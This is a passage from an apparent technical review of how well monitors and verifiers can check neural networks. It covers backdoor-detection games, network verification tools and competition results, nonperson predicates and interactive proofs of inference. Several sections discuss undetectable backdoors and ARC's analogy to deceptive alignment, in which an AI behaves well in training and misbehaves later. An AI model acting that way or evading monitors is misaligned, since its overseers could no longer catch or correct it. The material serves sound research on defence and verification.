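Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a game to study when a monitor can catch a function behaving abnormally. A *backdoor* is a change to a function that makes it misbehave on particular inputs, called triggers, while it behaves normally almost everywhere else. Both players know which class of functions is in use, and every function in it outputs 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

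1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an original function from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class that gives a different output on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

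The defender sees the function's complete description, but only has to judge the input it is given. Requiring it to tell whether a model contains a backdoor without a specific input would be too demanding, because a backdoor can be planted so that no efficient auditor can detect it.

The order of the steps also matters. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing the original function, they could put the odd behaviour in the original and remove it from the altered version. The two cases could then look identical, so the defender could only guess.

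How well a defender with unlimited time can do depends on how rich the class of functions is. The usual measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, rules of the form "output 1 for every number above some threshold, and 0 otherwise" have a VC dimension of 1. Such rules can give any single number a 0 or a 1, but they can't give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

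The defender draws a random sample of inputs and uses the function's outputs on them to predict its output on the suspicious input. If the prediction differs from the actual output, the defender records a vote for "trigger". It repeats this with fresh samples and goes with the majority. A larger sample improves the prediction but is more likely to include inputs that the attacker has altered, so the paper uses samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, where ε is the maximum fraction of altered inputs. With a VC dimension of 10 and at most one altered input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 1.5 games in 10,000.

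In general, the defender's lowest achievable chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, capped at the one half that comes from guessing. The defender can't do better because the attacker can confine the game to a set of inputs on which every pattern of outputs is allowed. The defender then can't infer the correct output on the trigger from the outputs on the other inputs.

The prediction method behind this result takes exponential time, so a defender with limited time may not be able to run it. But for some classes, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, to any desired accuracy and with high probability. The defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions instead, so any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently.

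Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. Only about one in a million uniformly random inputs reaches any particular branch that is 20 questions long. An attacker who may alter only very few inputs must therefore usually place the trigger on a long branch. In a tree with 1,000 branches, at most about 0.1% of random inputs face 20 questions or more, so the defender can follow the input through the tree and raise the alarm if the branch is too long. This takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic* because it examines how the function reached its output.

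A monitor that reads activations is meant to do this, but it's not clear how far the idea extends. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input, even though none of its parts ever receives an unusual combination of signals. A defender who looked for strange internal activity would miss this trigger input, though one who first simplified the formula might find it.

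**General circuits.** A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, unrelated to the circuits that researchers look for inside neural networks. Polynomial-size circuits can carry out any computation that runs in polynomial time. For these circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing, even if the attacker changes the output on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

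A defender with unlimited time would win almost all of these games, because the VC dimension of the class is only polynomial in *n* while ε is exponentially small. So the defender has enough information to win and is limited only by time. Großmann cites related results showing that filters with less computing power than the model they guard face similar limits.

These assumptions are standard, but nobody has proved them, and if P equals NP, one-way functions cannot exist. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 28 November 2026) reported speculation about unpublished AI breakthroughs and what a solution to P versus NP would endanger.

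### Do trained networks resemble the hard cases?

None of these proofs uses a network produced by ordinary training. One uses a network with a logic puzzle built into it, another uses a network with a very large counter built in, and in the game an attacker designs the function to defeat the defender. Großmann, who argues that alignment is not solvable, accepts that such results concern the worst case and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

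The paper that proved the problem NP-complete also contains some of the best evidence that real cases can be easier. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. In the worst case, a checker has to consider two possibilities for every ReLU, that it passes on its sum or that it outputs 0, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Their algorithm splits a ReLU into these two possibilities only when it has to, and many never need to be split. It proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to image-processing networks, also notes that many cases need no splitting.

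But a language model has far more than 300 units. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that transformers remain largely out of reach for verification tools, despite a decade of progress on simpler networks. The aircraft properties were also easy to state as limits on a few numbers, while nobody can yet state a property like "models a person" that way.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might give networks an internal structure that makes circuits easy to find. They think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that do not match the network. But this is weak evidence that circuits are hard to find, because they also say that these methods solve an easier problem with many possible answers. The methods could therefore disagree even if the smallest circuit were easy to find.

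Christiano and colleagues don't expect ordinary training to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof, but they think a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They note that reverse-engineering such networks is still a research problem. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains their interest in backdoors. An AI that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later resembles a function with a backdoor, and the trigger is whatever lets it recognize that training is over.

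The analogy is imperfect, and the differences could make a real monitor's task harder or easier. A deceptive AI doesn't have to work for a randomly drawn trigger, so defences that exploit the random draw might fail. Defences that relearn the function are also suspect, because a similar learning process produced the deception. But a real monitor can have the training data and a record of the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, the defender could easily find the trigger with the secret key that the attacker used to build the function. A training record might help in the same way, though nobody has shown that it does.

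To connect the theorems to real networks, researchers could train networks of increasing size on one task and measure how long an exact checker takes to settle the same property in each. If the time kept multiplying with every few units added, trained networks would look like the hard cases. Researchers could also test whether training ever produces transformers with the giant counters used in the EXPSPACE proof. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact solutions, and suggest looking for classes of transformer that cannot contain the counters and so might be easier to verify.

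Theorists could narrow the gap by proving that networks produced by a specified training process are hard to classify on average, or by identifying a feature of trained networks that makes a fast method work. ARC's conjecture that surprising structure always has an explanation would, if true, be a step towards the second. Christiano and colleagues also propose changing the game so that the defender learns how the function was produced. A proof that efficient defence is impossible even with that knowledge would be a much more serious problem for real monitors than the existing theorem, because it would not depend on the attacker keeping the construction secret.

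## Tests that may answer "don't know"

Most of these hardness results assume a monitor that must give a verdict on every target. A monitor that may answer "don't know" can avoid much of the difficulty by giving up completeness while staying sound, meaning that any verdict it does give is correct. Specialists in program analysis have accepted this trade-off since the 1970s, and they check some flight-control software with sound but incomplete methods.

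### Running a program on descriptions

Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the general method in *Abstract Interpretation* (1977). One of their examples is the rule of signs. We can tell that −1515 × 17 is negative without multiplying, because a negative number times a positive one is always negative. But a negative plus a positive can have either sign, so an analyser that tracks only signs has to answer "don't know" for −1515 + 17.

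A program's *concrete states* are the values it can hold. An *abstract state* is a short description that covers a set of them, such as "negative" or "between 1 and 6". The *abstraction* map, written α, turns a set of concrete states into the tightest available description. The *concretisation* map, written γ, turns a description into the set of all states that fit it. If the descriptions are intervals, α turns the set {1, 4, 6} into [1, 6], and γ turns [1, 6] into every number from 1 to 6. Applying α and then γ can add states, such as 2 and 5 here, but it never loses any.

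The analyser then runs the program on descriptions instead of values. For each operation *f* it uses an abstract version that must cover every possible result, so if a state fits the input description, *f* of that state must fit the output description. For instance, adding [1, 6] and [2, 3] gives [3, 9]. When every step obeys this rule, the descriptions cover every state the program can reach, and usually some that it can't. The test is therefore sound, meaning that if none of the covered states is bad, the program is safe. If one of them is bad, the program may never reach it, so the answer is "don't know".

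Analysing loops takes one more technique. Suppose a program starts with *x* = 0 and adds 2 forever. The intervals [0, 0], [0, 2], [0, 4] and so on keep growing, so the analysis would never finish. The Cousots introduced *widening*, which replaces a bound with infinity if it keeps growing. This gives [0, ∞), which another pass through the loop doesn't change, so the analysis stops even though the program doesn't. It proves that *x* is never negative. It can't prove that *x* is never 7, because 7 lies in the interval, but an analyser that also tracked whether *x* is odd or even could.

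An analyser describes every intermediate value, so it can prove some properties of a program's internal steps as well as its output. Given the input 100, the program that uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 calculates 101, then 10,100, then 5050. An analyser following those steps would prove that the program never holds 4950.

In 2003 Astrée, an analyser built by a team that included the Cousots, proved that the 132,000-line primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors such as division by zero. The analysis succeeded on a program this large partly because the team had chosen descriptions to suit this family of programs and refined them until the false alarms disappeared. Astrée would probably have raised many false alarms on an arbitrary program of the same length.

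### Bounding a small network

Suppose a tiny network takes any number *x* from −1 to 1 and computes *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so *y* is the absolute value of *x*, and its true range is 0 to 1. Suppose a monitor tries to prove that *y* is at most 1.5.

When *x* ranges from −1 to 1, interval analysis gives [0, 1] as the range of ReLU(*x*). It gives the same range for ReLU(−*x*), since −*x* also ranges from −1 to 1. Adding the intervals gives [0, 2], which includes numbers above 1.5, so the answer is "don't know". The sum could reach 2 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval analysis can't rule this out because it bounds each term separately.

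One remedy is to split the input range at zero and analyse each half. For *x* from −1 to 0, ReLU(*x*) is always 0 and ReLU(−*x*) lies in [0, 1], so *y* lies in [0, 1]. The other half gives the same bounds on *y*, with the roles of the two terms swapped. Together, the two halves give the exact range of *y*, which proves the claim.

A *zonotope* avoids the split by tracking how each quantity depends on *x*. It writes each quantity as a sum of shared terms plus a bounded error term. Here ReLU(*x*) becomes *x*/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4, which covers the true value for every *x* in the range, and ReLU(−*x*) becomes −*x*/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4. When the analyser adds them, the *x* terms cancel and leave 1/2 ± 1/2, which is exactly the range 0 to 1.

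*Linear relaxation* bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines. On this range, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. These two upper bounds add up to 1 for every *x*, which proves the claim again.

These finer methods can fail as well. A network can compute the larger of two numbers *x* and *y* as *x* + ReLU(*y* − *x*). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 1. But *y* − *x* ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line for the ReLU is (*y* − *x* + 1)/2, and the bound on the output becomes (*x* + *y* + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Splitting on the ReLU helps here too. If *y* − *x* is negative, the output is *x*, and otherwise it is *y*, so it is at most 1 in both cases.

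Verification tools automate this with *branch and bound*. They compute bounds for the whole problem, and if those are too loose, they split the problem in two and try again on each part. They set aside the parts that pass. If a part contains a real violation, they will eventually find an input that shows it.

### Proved limits on precision

Splitting can take a lot of computation, so it helps if the bounds are tight to begin with. Whether they can be depends partly on the network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev showed in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact interval bounds. A designer who is free to choose the network can therefore, in principle, choose one that is easy to check, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this network is small or that training would find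 it.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev then proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about its behaviour around those points that interval analysis can't prove. This is compatible with the 2020 theorem, which is about a network built to suit a given function, because the statement in the 2021 theorem is chosen after the network is fixed.

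Linear relaxation doesn't remove the limit. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024), Baader, Müller and colleagues found that finer relaxations can handle more functions of one variable exactly. But for some simple functions of several variables, no ReLU network gets exact bounds from any method that relaxes one ReLU at a time, even the tightest. Unless such a method also splits the problem into cases, it must sometimes answer "don't know" about a true claim, however the network is designed.

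Splitting each ReLU into its two cases eventually yields an answer for any finite ReLU network, because there are only finitely many combinations to check. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe PyRAT, a tool based on abstract interpretation, as complete in this sense, meaning that it will always reach a true or false verdict on ReLU networks "given enough time". But there may be too many combinations to try, so a "don't know" from such a tool often just means that it ran out of time.

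### What the tools can verify

The competition has compared these tools every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools and 3,618 problems. A typical problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The tool has to prove that the condition holds throughout the region or produce an input that breaks it. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for giving no answer and −150 for a wrong answer, so a tool that guesses needs fifteen correct answers to make up for one wrong one.

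The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track. Three tools solved all 186 problems about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the 2017 Reluplex paper, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The original checks had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished. Another set of 100 problems uses the construction behind the NP-completeness proof to encode 3-SAT puzzles of up to 100 variables as networks. Four tools solved all of them. Large puzzles are still out of reach in the worst case, but the tools can solve larger ones than the theorem might suggest.

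The networks range from about 100 parameters (weights and similar numbers set by training) to 138 million, but size alone doesn't predict difficulty well. The winner proved all 18 properties for the largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16. Each property is that small changes to an image, affecting a single pixel in some cases and every pixel in others, don't change its classification. The winner proved 123 of 200 properties across two vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers gave them just two or three narrow layers because attention is hard to bound. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the 200 problems, also made them harder by removing images that a basic method could verify, so the 61.5% success rate doesn't apply to ordinary images.

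A tool called ACT reported success on all 200. Those results may be correct, but the same filtering had also removed images for which an attack could find a violation, so a tool that answered "proved" every time without checking anything might have scored just as well. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere on the main track.

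Abstract interpretation is sound in theory, but a tool that implements it can have bugs. Rounding can also make a bound that is correct in exact arithmetic slightly wrong on a real machine. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none on the main track, although its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. The organisers found most of these errors by comparing the tools' answers, because the right answer isn't known for every problem, so a mistake that all the tools shared could go unnoticed.

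Language models are even harder to certify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied zonotope-style bounds to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to try to certify that small changes to the numbers representing a text don't change the predicted next token. The method multiplies its error margin by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases at one size of change, but some of its verdicts were wrong. A factor of 2 removed every known error in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, and the certified share fell to 40%. Choosing a factor because tests stop finding errors gives good evidence that the verdicts are right, but not a proof.

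Engineers can also train networks to be easy to verify. One problem set includes image classifiers trained with interval bounds for this purpose. One of them classifies 83.5% of its test images correctly, and a tool can prove that 66% stay correctly classified when every pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes up to 8/255, another such network classifies 57% correctly, and 35% provably stay correct. Even so, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks across six of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. Training for verifiability matters here because a monitor's builders may have some influence over the target, which none of the worst-case theorems allows for.

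### Which lists can a gatekeeper check?

Pérez-Acle, whose impossibility results concern gatekeepers that must judge every program, also asks what a gatekeeper can still guarantee. Let *P* be the set of harmless programs, which the gatekeeper may admit, and let *O* be the subset of *P* that it must admit because somebody needs them. An acceptable gatekeeper admits a set *A* that contains all of *O* and nothing outside *P*. Its designer decides which of the other programs in *P* it admits.

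By the theorem, such a gatekeeper exists exactly when there is a checkable list *A* of this kind. If the gatekeeper must always answer, a procedure must be able to decide in finite time whether any given program is on the list. If the gatekeeper may sometimes never answer, it is enough that a procedure eventually confirms every program on the list and no others. The proof is short. The programs that a working gatekeeper admits form such a list, and any such list can be used as a gatekeeper.

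The theorem doesn't assume that the rule concerns outward behaviour, so it also applies to rules about whether a program is a person. For a nonperson predicate, *P* is everything that isn't a person and *O* is whatever an AI needs to be useful. If *O* is finite, a list exists, because a gatekeeper could compare each submission with the thousand or million approved texts. The hard part is knowing that none of the approved programs is a person, and the theorem doesn't make that easier.

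The eBPF verifier in Linux is a working gatekeeper of this sort. It inspects small programs that users want to run inside the core of the operating system and admits only those it can prove safe. It rejects some harmless programs, but this is tolerable because programmers can usually rewrite them to do the same job in a way the verifier accepts.

Pérez-Acle measured how many permitted machines a crude list leaves out, using every possible machine of a simple kind with three, four or five states. For the rule against opening the safe, the list includes only machines that don't contain the forbidden operation. For the rule about keeping a secret, it includes only machines that publish nothing. For the rule that a machine must always answer, it includes only machines without loops. None of these lists includes a forbidden machine.

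| Rule | Permitted machines admitted, three states | Five states |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| Keep the secret | 35.3% | 10.9% |
| Always answer | 100% | 100% |

Of the 2,744 machines with three states, 1,850 never open the safe, and the list admits about 1,330 of those. The other 520 or so contain the forbidden operation in a state they never reach. The share of safe machines that the list admits presumably falls as machines get larger because a larger machine has more places for an operation that never runs.

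These losses come from the crudeness of the lists, not from undecidability, since an exact test exists for machines this small. Better evidence can settle many more cases. Pérez-Acle's more careful methods can recognise, for example, that a run has begun to repeat itself. On all programs of up to four instructions, they settled 98.2% of cases for the rule about the safe and 42.6% of the cases whose answer was known for the rule about secrets, and they were never wrong. Still, the figures in the table fall steeply with only two extra states, so a simple list may not keep up as targets grow.

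### Why physics is not a safe category

A nonperson predicate can't safely clear a whole category, such as weather models, spreadsheets or simulations of colliding balls, if that category is *Turing-complete*. This means that for every program, some member of the category carries out the same computation.

Colliding balls are such a category. In 1982 the physicists Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made of frictionless billiard balls. A ball at a given place and time stands for 1, and no ball stands for 0. When two balls meet where their paths cross, they collide and bounce onto new paths. A ball that arrives alone rolls straight on. A ball therefore appears on a new path only if both were present, which computes "A and B". With fixed walls to redirect the balls, enough of these crossings can carry out any calculation.

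Somebody could arrange the balls so that their collisions compute what a simulation of Alice computes. A rule that cleared every simulation of colliding balls would then clear a person, unless being a person depends on more than the computation. The program would contain only the laws of motion and a long list of starting positions, and inspecting the laws would not reveal her. The gravitational loophole that Yudkowsky feared is one case of this problem.

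A predicate can still clear particular members of the category. For example, a model of the Sun and eight planets might store three coordinates and three speeds for each body, at 64 bits per number. Its entire changing state would be 3,456 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text. Almost everyone would agree that a computation with so little memory is not a person, whatever their theory of personhood. A limit on memory is therefore plausibly a sound test, and it is better than the rocks test.

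Size alone doesn't rule out that a weather model encodes Alice, because a serious weather model stores billions of numbers, and a model that predicts people well may need about as many. Starting values taken from weather stations are also extremely unlikely to encode her, but this argument covers only the typical case. It fails if the AI can choose the starting values itself and some choices happen to predict people better.

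Clearing each part of a computation doesn't clear the whole. A single multiplication is not a person, so a sound test may clear it. But a long enough series of multiplications and additions can simulate a person, and an AI that submitted one step at a time could get the whole simulation approved. The test has to judge as a whole everything the AI will run, including the results it keeps from earlier steps. Engineers therefore can't prove nonpersonhood part by part, as they do with some other properties.

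### A test that might contain a person

The test is itself a computation, and it must not create a person while it examines its target. Even an analysis that never runs the target could create one, for instance by reasoning through a simulated mind's thoughts to work out what it would do next. This could happen even if running the target would not have created anyone. The builders therefore need to know that the test, as applied to this target, is not a person. If they use the same test to find out, they have to run it on a larger computation, the test applied to the target, and that new run would need to be checked first, and so on without end.

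Abstract interpretation makes this worry concrete. An analyser whose only description is "any state" gives no information about the program and surely simulates nobody. At the other extreme, if each description fits exactly one state, the analysis is an ordinary run of the program. Useful analyses fall between these extremes. An analyser that tracked Alice's possible states in broad intervals would probably not be simulating her, but when the result is inconclusive, branch and bound splits those intervals into ever smaller pieces. Nobody can say how small the pieces can get before tracking them amounts to running many slightly different Alices. Greater precision therefore reduces the number of "don't know" answers but increases the risk that the test simulates her.

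Pérez-Acle's result on time limits supports the same conclusion, since a check that is always faster than running the program must sometimes be wrong or abstain. A nonperson predicate has to be faster than running the target, or at least different, because its purpose is to prevent that run. When it can't answer correctly, the only safe option is to abstain.

The regress stops at simple tests. A program that reads how much memory a target will use and compares it with a limit needs very little memory, so it meets the limit itself. People can see that it is harmless without any further test. They could then use it to clear slightly more powerful tests that also stay within the limit. They can't use it to clear a test that reasons in depth about detailed models of people, because there is no reason to think such a test would stay within the limit.

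### The missing specification

Even a precise, harmless and fast analyser would need a definition of which states are bad. Every problem in the competition comes with a *specification*, a set of inequalities such as "output 3 stays below output 7". A new version of the specification format, released in 2026, also allows conditions that compare several networks. Neither version helps with "models a person", which nobody has managed to write as inequalities over activations, partly because people disagree about what a person is.

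Image recognition has a milder form of the same problem. Nobody can write down inequalities that define which images contain a cat. The competition instead starts from an image with a known label and checks whether the network gives every nearby image the same label. A proof extends the known label to a small neighbourhood of images, but it can't supply that label or show that the network recognises cats in general. A similar proof about persons would have to start from a computation already known not to be a person, and it would cover only computations very close to that one.

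The problem set on language uses paraphrases of sentences such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a machine. It converts each paraphrase into a point with 30 coordinates, and the region to verify is the smallest box around the points. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, but they verified only a classifier of about 4,000 parameters. The proof did not cover the language model that turned sentences into points, or the assumption that the box contains every paraphrase that matters.

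Another set of problems uses a second network as the specification. One network generates camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The tools treat the pair as a single network and prove that the estimate stays close to the request. The winner settled 20 of these 21 problems, on networks of up to 68 million parameters. An engineer could similarly train a detector for models of people, attach it to the target's activations, and prove that its score stays low for every input in some region, including inputs that nobody had tried. Whether a low score means that the target isn't modeling a person would still depend entirely on the detector.

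## Having the stronger system prove its answer

The monitors described so far have to reach a verdict by themselves. Another approach leaves most of the work to the stronger system, which has to prove its answer. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as with the 300 mutual friends, so a weak verifier may be able to rely on a strong prover without trusting it.

A monitor usually wants to know that something is absent, for example that no input makes a network misbehave. For some networks, the shortest written proof of that is probably too long to read. In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a verifier can often check such a claim by asking the prover random questions instead of reading a long proof.

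Suppose a colour-blind man has two pens that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts the pens behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. If the pens were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers in a row, the man can be confident that the pens differ, even though he can't see the difference. He still doesn't know that they differ in colour, because the friend might be telling them apart by a scratch.

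### Interactive proofs and PSPACE

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in 1985. A prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier that runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. The verifier then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) defines such a system by two error rates. The *completeness error* is the chance that the verifier rejects a true claim when the prover follows the protocol. The *soundness error* is the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. The game with the pens has a completeness error of zero and a soundness error of about one in a million.

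PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, because a computer can try candidate solutions one at a time, reusing the same memory. For the same reason, it contains the problem of confirming that no solution exists.

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the *sumcheck protocol*. Adi Shamir built on it to prove that IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs, equals PSPACE. Showing that everything in IP is also in PSPACE is fairly easy, because a computer with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation and calculate the prover's best chance of success. The surprising result is that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof.

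### The sumcheck protocol

The protocol applies to sums, so the first step is to turn logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*. A logic puzzle then becomes a polynomial that equals 1 for every solution and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. The sum of its values over all combinations is the number of solutions. The two-clause puzzle from the discussion of ReLU networks has six solutions among its eight combinations, so its sum is 6. Claiming that a puzzle has no solution is the same as claiming that its sum is 0.

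The sum of a polynomial over every 0/1 assignment to 100 variables has about 10³⁰ terms. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about how a language model was trained, explains how a verifier can check the total with work proportional to the number of variables, plus one evaluation of the polynomial.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so 20 counts as 3. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + *x*. The prover claims that the values of *g* over all four choices of *x* and *y* from 0 and 1 add up to 3. This is true because the values are 0, 0, 1 and 2.

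1. The prover adds up *g* over *y* only and leaves *x* open. This gives *X* + 2*X*, so it sends 3*X*.
2. The verifier checks that the values of 3*X* at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which they do. It then picks a random number, say 5. Since 3 × 5 = 15, the claim is now that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 15.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, *Y*), which is 5*Y* + 5.
4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 10, add up to 15. It then picks another random number, say 7. The claim is now that *g*(5, 7) = 5 × 7 + 5 = 40, which is 6 modulo 17.
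5. The verifier calculates *g*(5, 7) itself, gets 6, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 4. It can't send 3*X*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so it might send 2*X* + 1, whose values are 1 and 3. This passes the check. But two different lines meet at no more than one point, and these meet at *X* = 1. If the verifier picks *X* = 5, the prover has to defend a total of 11 when the true one is 15. It might then send *Y* + 5, which agrees with the true line only at *Y* = 0. If the verifier picks *Y* = 7, the claim becomes *g*(5, 7) = 12. The verifier computes *g*(5, 7), gets 6 and rejects.

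In each of the two rounds, at most one of the 17 possible picks turns a false claim into a true one, so the chance that a false claim goes undetected is at most 2/17, or about 12%. In general, the bound is the polynomial's degree in each variable times the number of variables, divided by the modulus. With a modulus of 2⁶¹ − 1, which is prime, the bound for this example falls below one in 10¹⁸. For a polynomial with 100 variables and degree 3 in each, it is still about one in 10¹⁶.

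The prover must not be able to predict the verifier's picks. If it knew the verifier would choose 5, it could send *X* + 10. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 21, which is 4 modulo 17, so the false total passes. The value at 5 is 15, which is correct, so the prover can answer honestly from then on.

The verifier also has to evaluate *g* itself at the end, because sumcheck only reduces a claim to a smaller one that still has to be checked (*zkLLMPoT*).

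### How far the theorem reaches

Because IP = PSPACE, interaction with a prover can overcome some of the earlier hardness results. Whether any input makes a finite ReLU network output 1 is a question in PSPACE, so a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier that no such input exists, even if every written proof would be too long. But deciding whether one of the idealised transformers with giant counters accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE, so no interactive protocol with a single prover works for all of these transformers. No such protocol exists for undecidable problems either.

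The prover's own workload is a more practical limit. To show that a puzzle has no solution, the prover may have to add up exponentially many terms, which is too many for even a very capable AI when the puzzle is large. Researchers therefore look for *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than the original computation. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) credits the first general construction to 2008 work by Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum. Their construction covers computations that have relatively few layers, each with many operations done in parallel, which is roughly how a neural network is structured.

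### Proving that a network produced an output

A user who sends a prompt to an AI company can't see which model answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The commitment is a short fingerprint of the model's weights, which the provider cannot later match to different weights.

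*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) builds such a system from sumcheck. A layer mostly multiplies and adds, so sumcheck can reduce a claim about its outputs to a claim about its inputs, and so on back through the network to the prompt. Tables of permitted input and output pairs handle the steps that aren't polynomials. Cryptographic evidence links the claims about weights to the fingerprint, so the verifier never needs the weights. A hash function computes the "random" picks from the messages so far, which removes the need for a live conversation and lets anyone check the resulting file later.

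These proofs have become much cheaper. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, took about 22 seconds in 2025 to prove a run of GPT-2, the small model from 2019. Solberg compares three systems for larger models:

| System | Model | Weights used per token | Tokens processed | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMa-2-13B | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s |
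| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s |

Sable generates proofs 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, though part of that comes from a faster processor, and zkLLM also hides the weights. Generating a Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, takes up 135 mebibytes and can be checked in 19 seconds on one processor core. Running the model on those tokens takes under two seconds on a graphics processor, so checking the proof is slower than rerunning the model, but the verifier needs neither a graphics processor nor the weights.

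Proofs from Anthropic's FlashProve hide the model's weights and take up about 19 megabytes, but by default each one covers only a single token. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times that of running the model. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can work in parallel, and its proofs take up less than 7 kilobytes per layer at the sizes tested.

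Solberg's proof applies to an exact version of the model that uses only whole numbers, not to the original, because ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic whose results can vary with the hardware and the order of operations. The exact version's top choice for the next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to provide proofs for models that companies serve in the usual way, but a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

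The other problem is that modular arithmetic treats numbers as equal if they differ by a multiple of the modulus, so a dishonest prover working modulo 17 could replace 3 with 20. Solberg uses a prime modulus of about 2.1 billion and adds checks that keep every quantity small enough to rule this out. The resulting soundness error is about 10⁻³¹, assuming the hash function behaves like a random one. A prover that finds a weakness in the hash function might be able to cheat, which is a more serious worry when the prover is the stronger system.

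### Checking what a model has learned

A proof of inference shows that a particular network gave an answer, but the network may be a bad one. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff asked how a verifier could check the result of an untrusted learner, as *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) recounts. They used the framework of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which here requires that, with high probability, the learned model's error rate is close to the lowest that any model in some class achieves.

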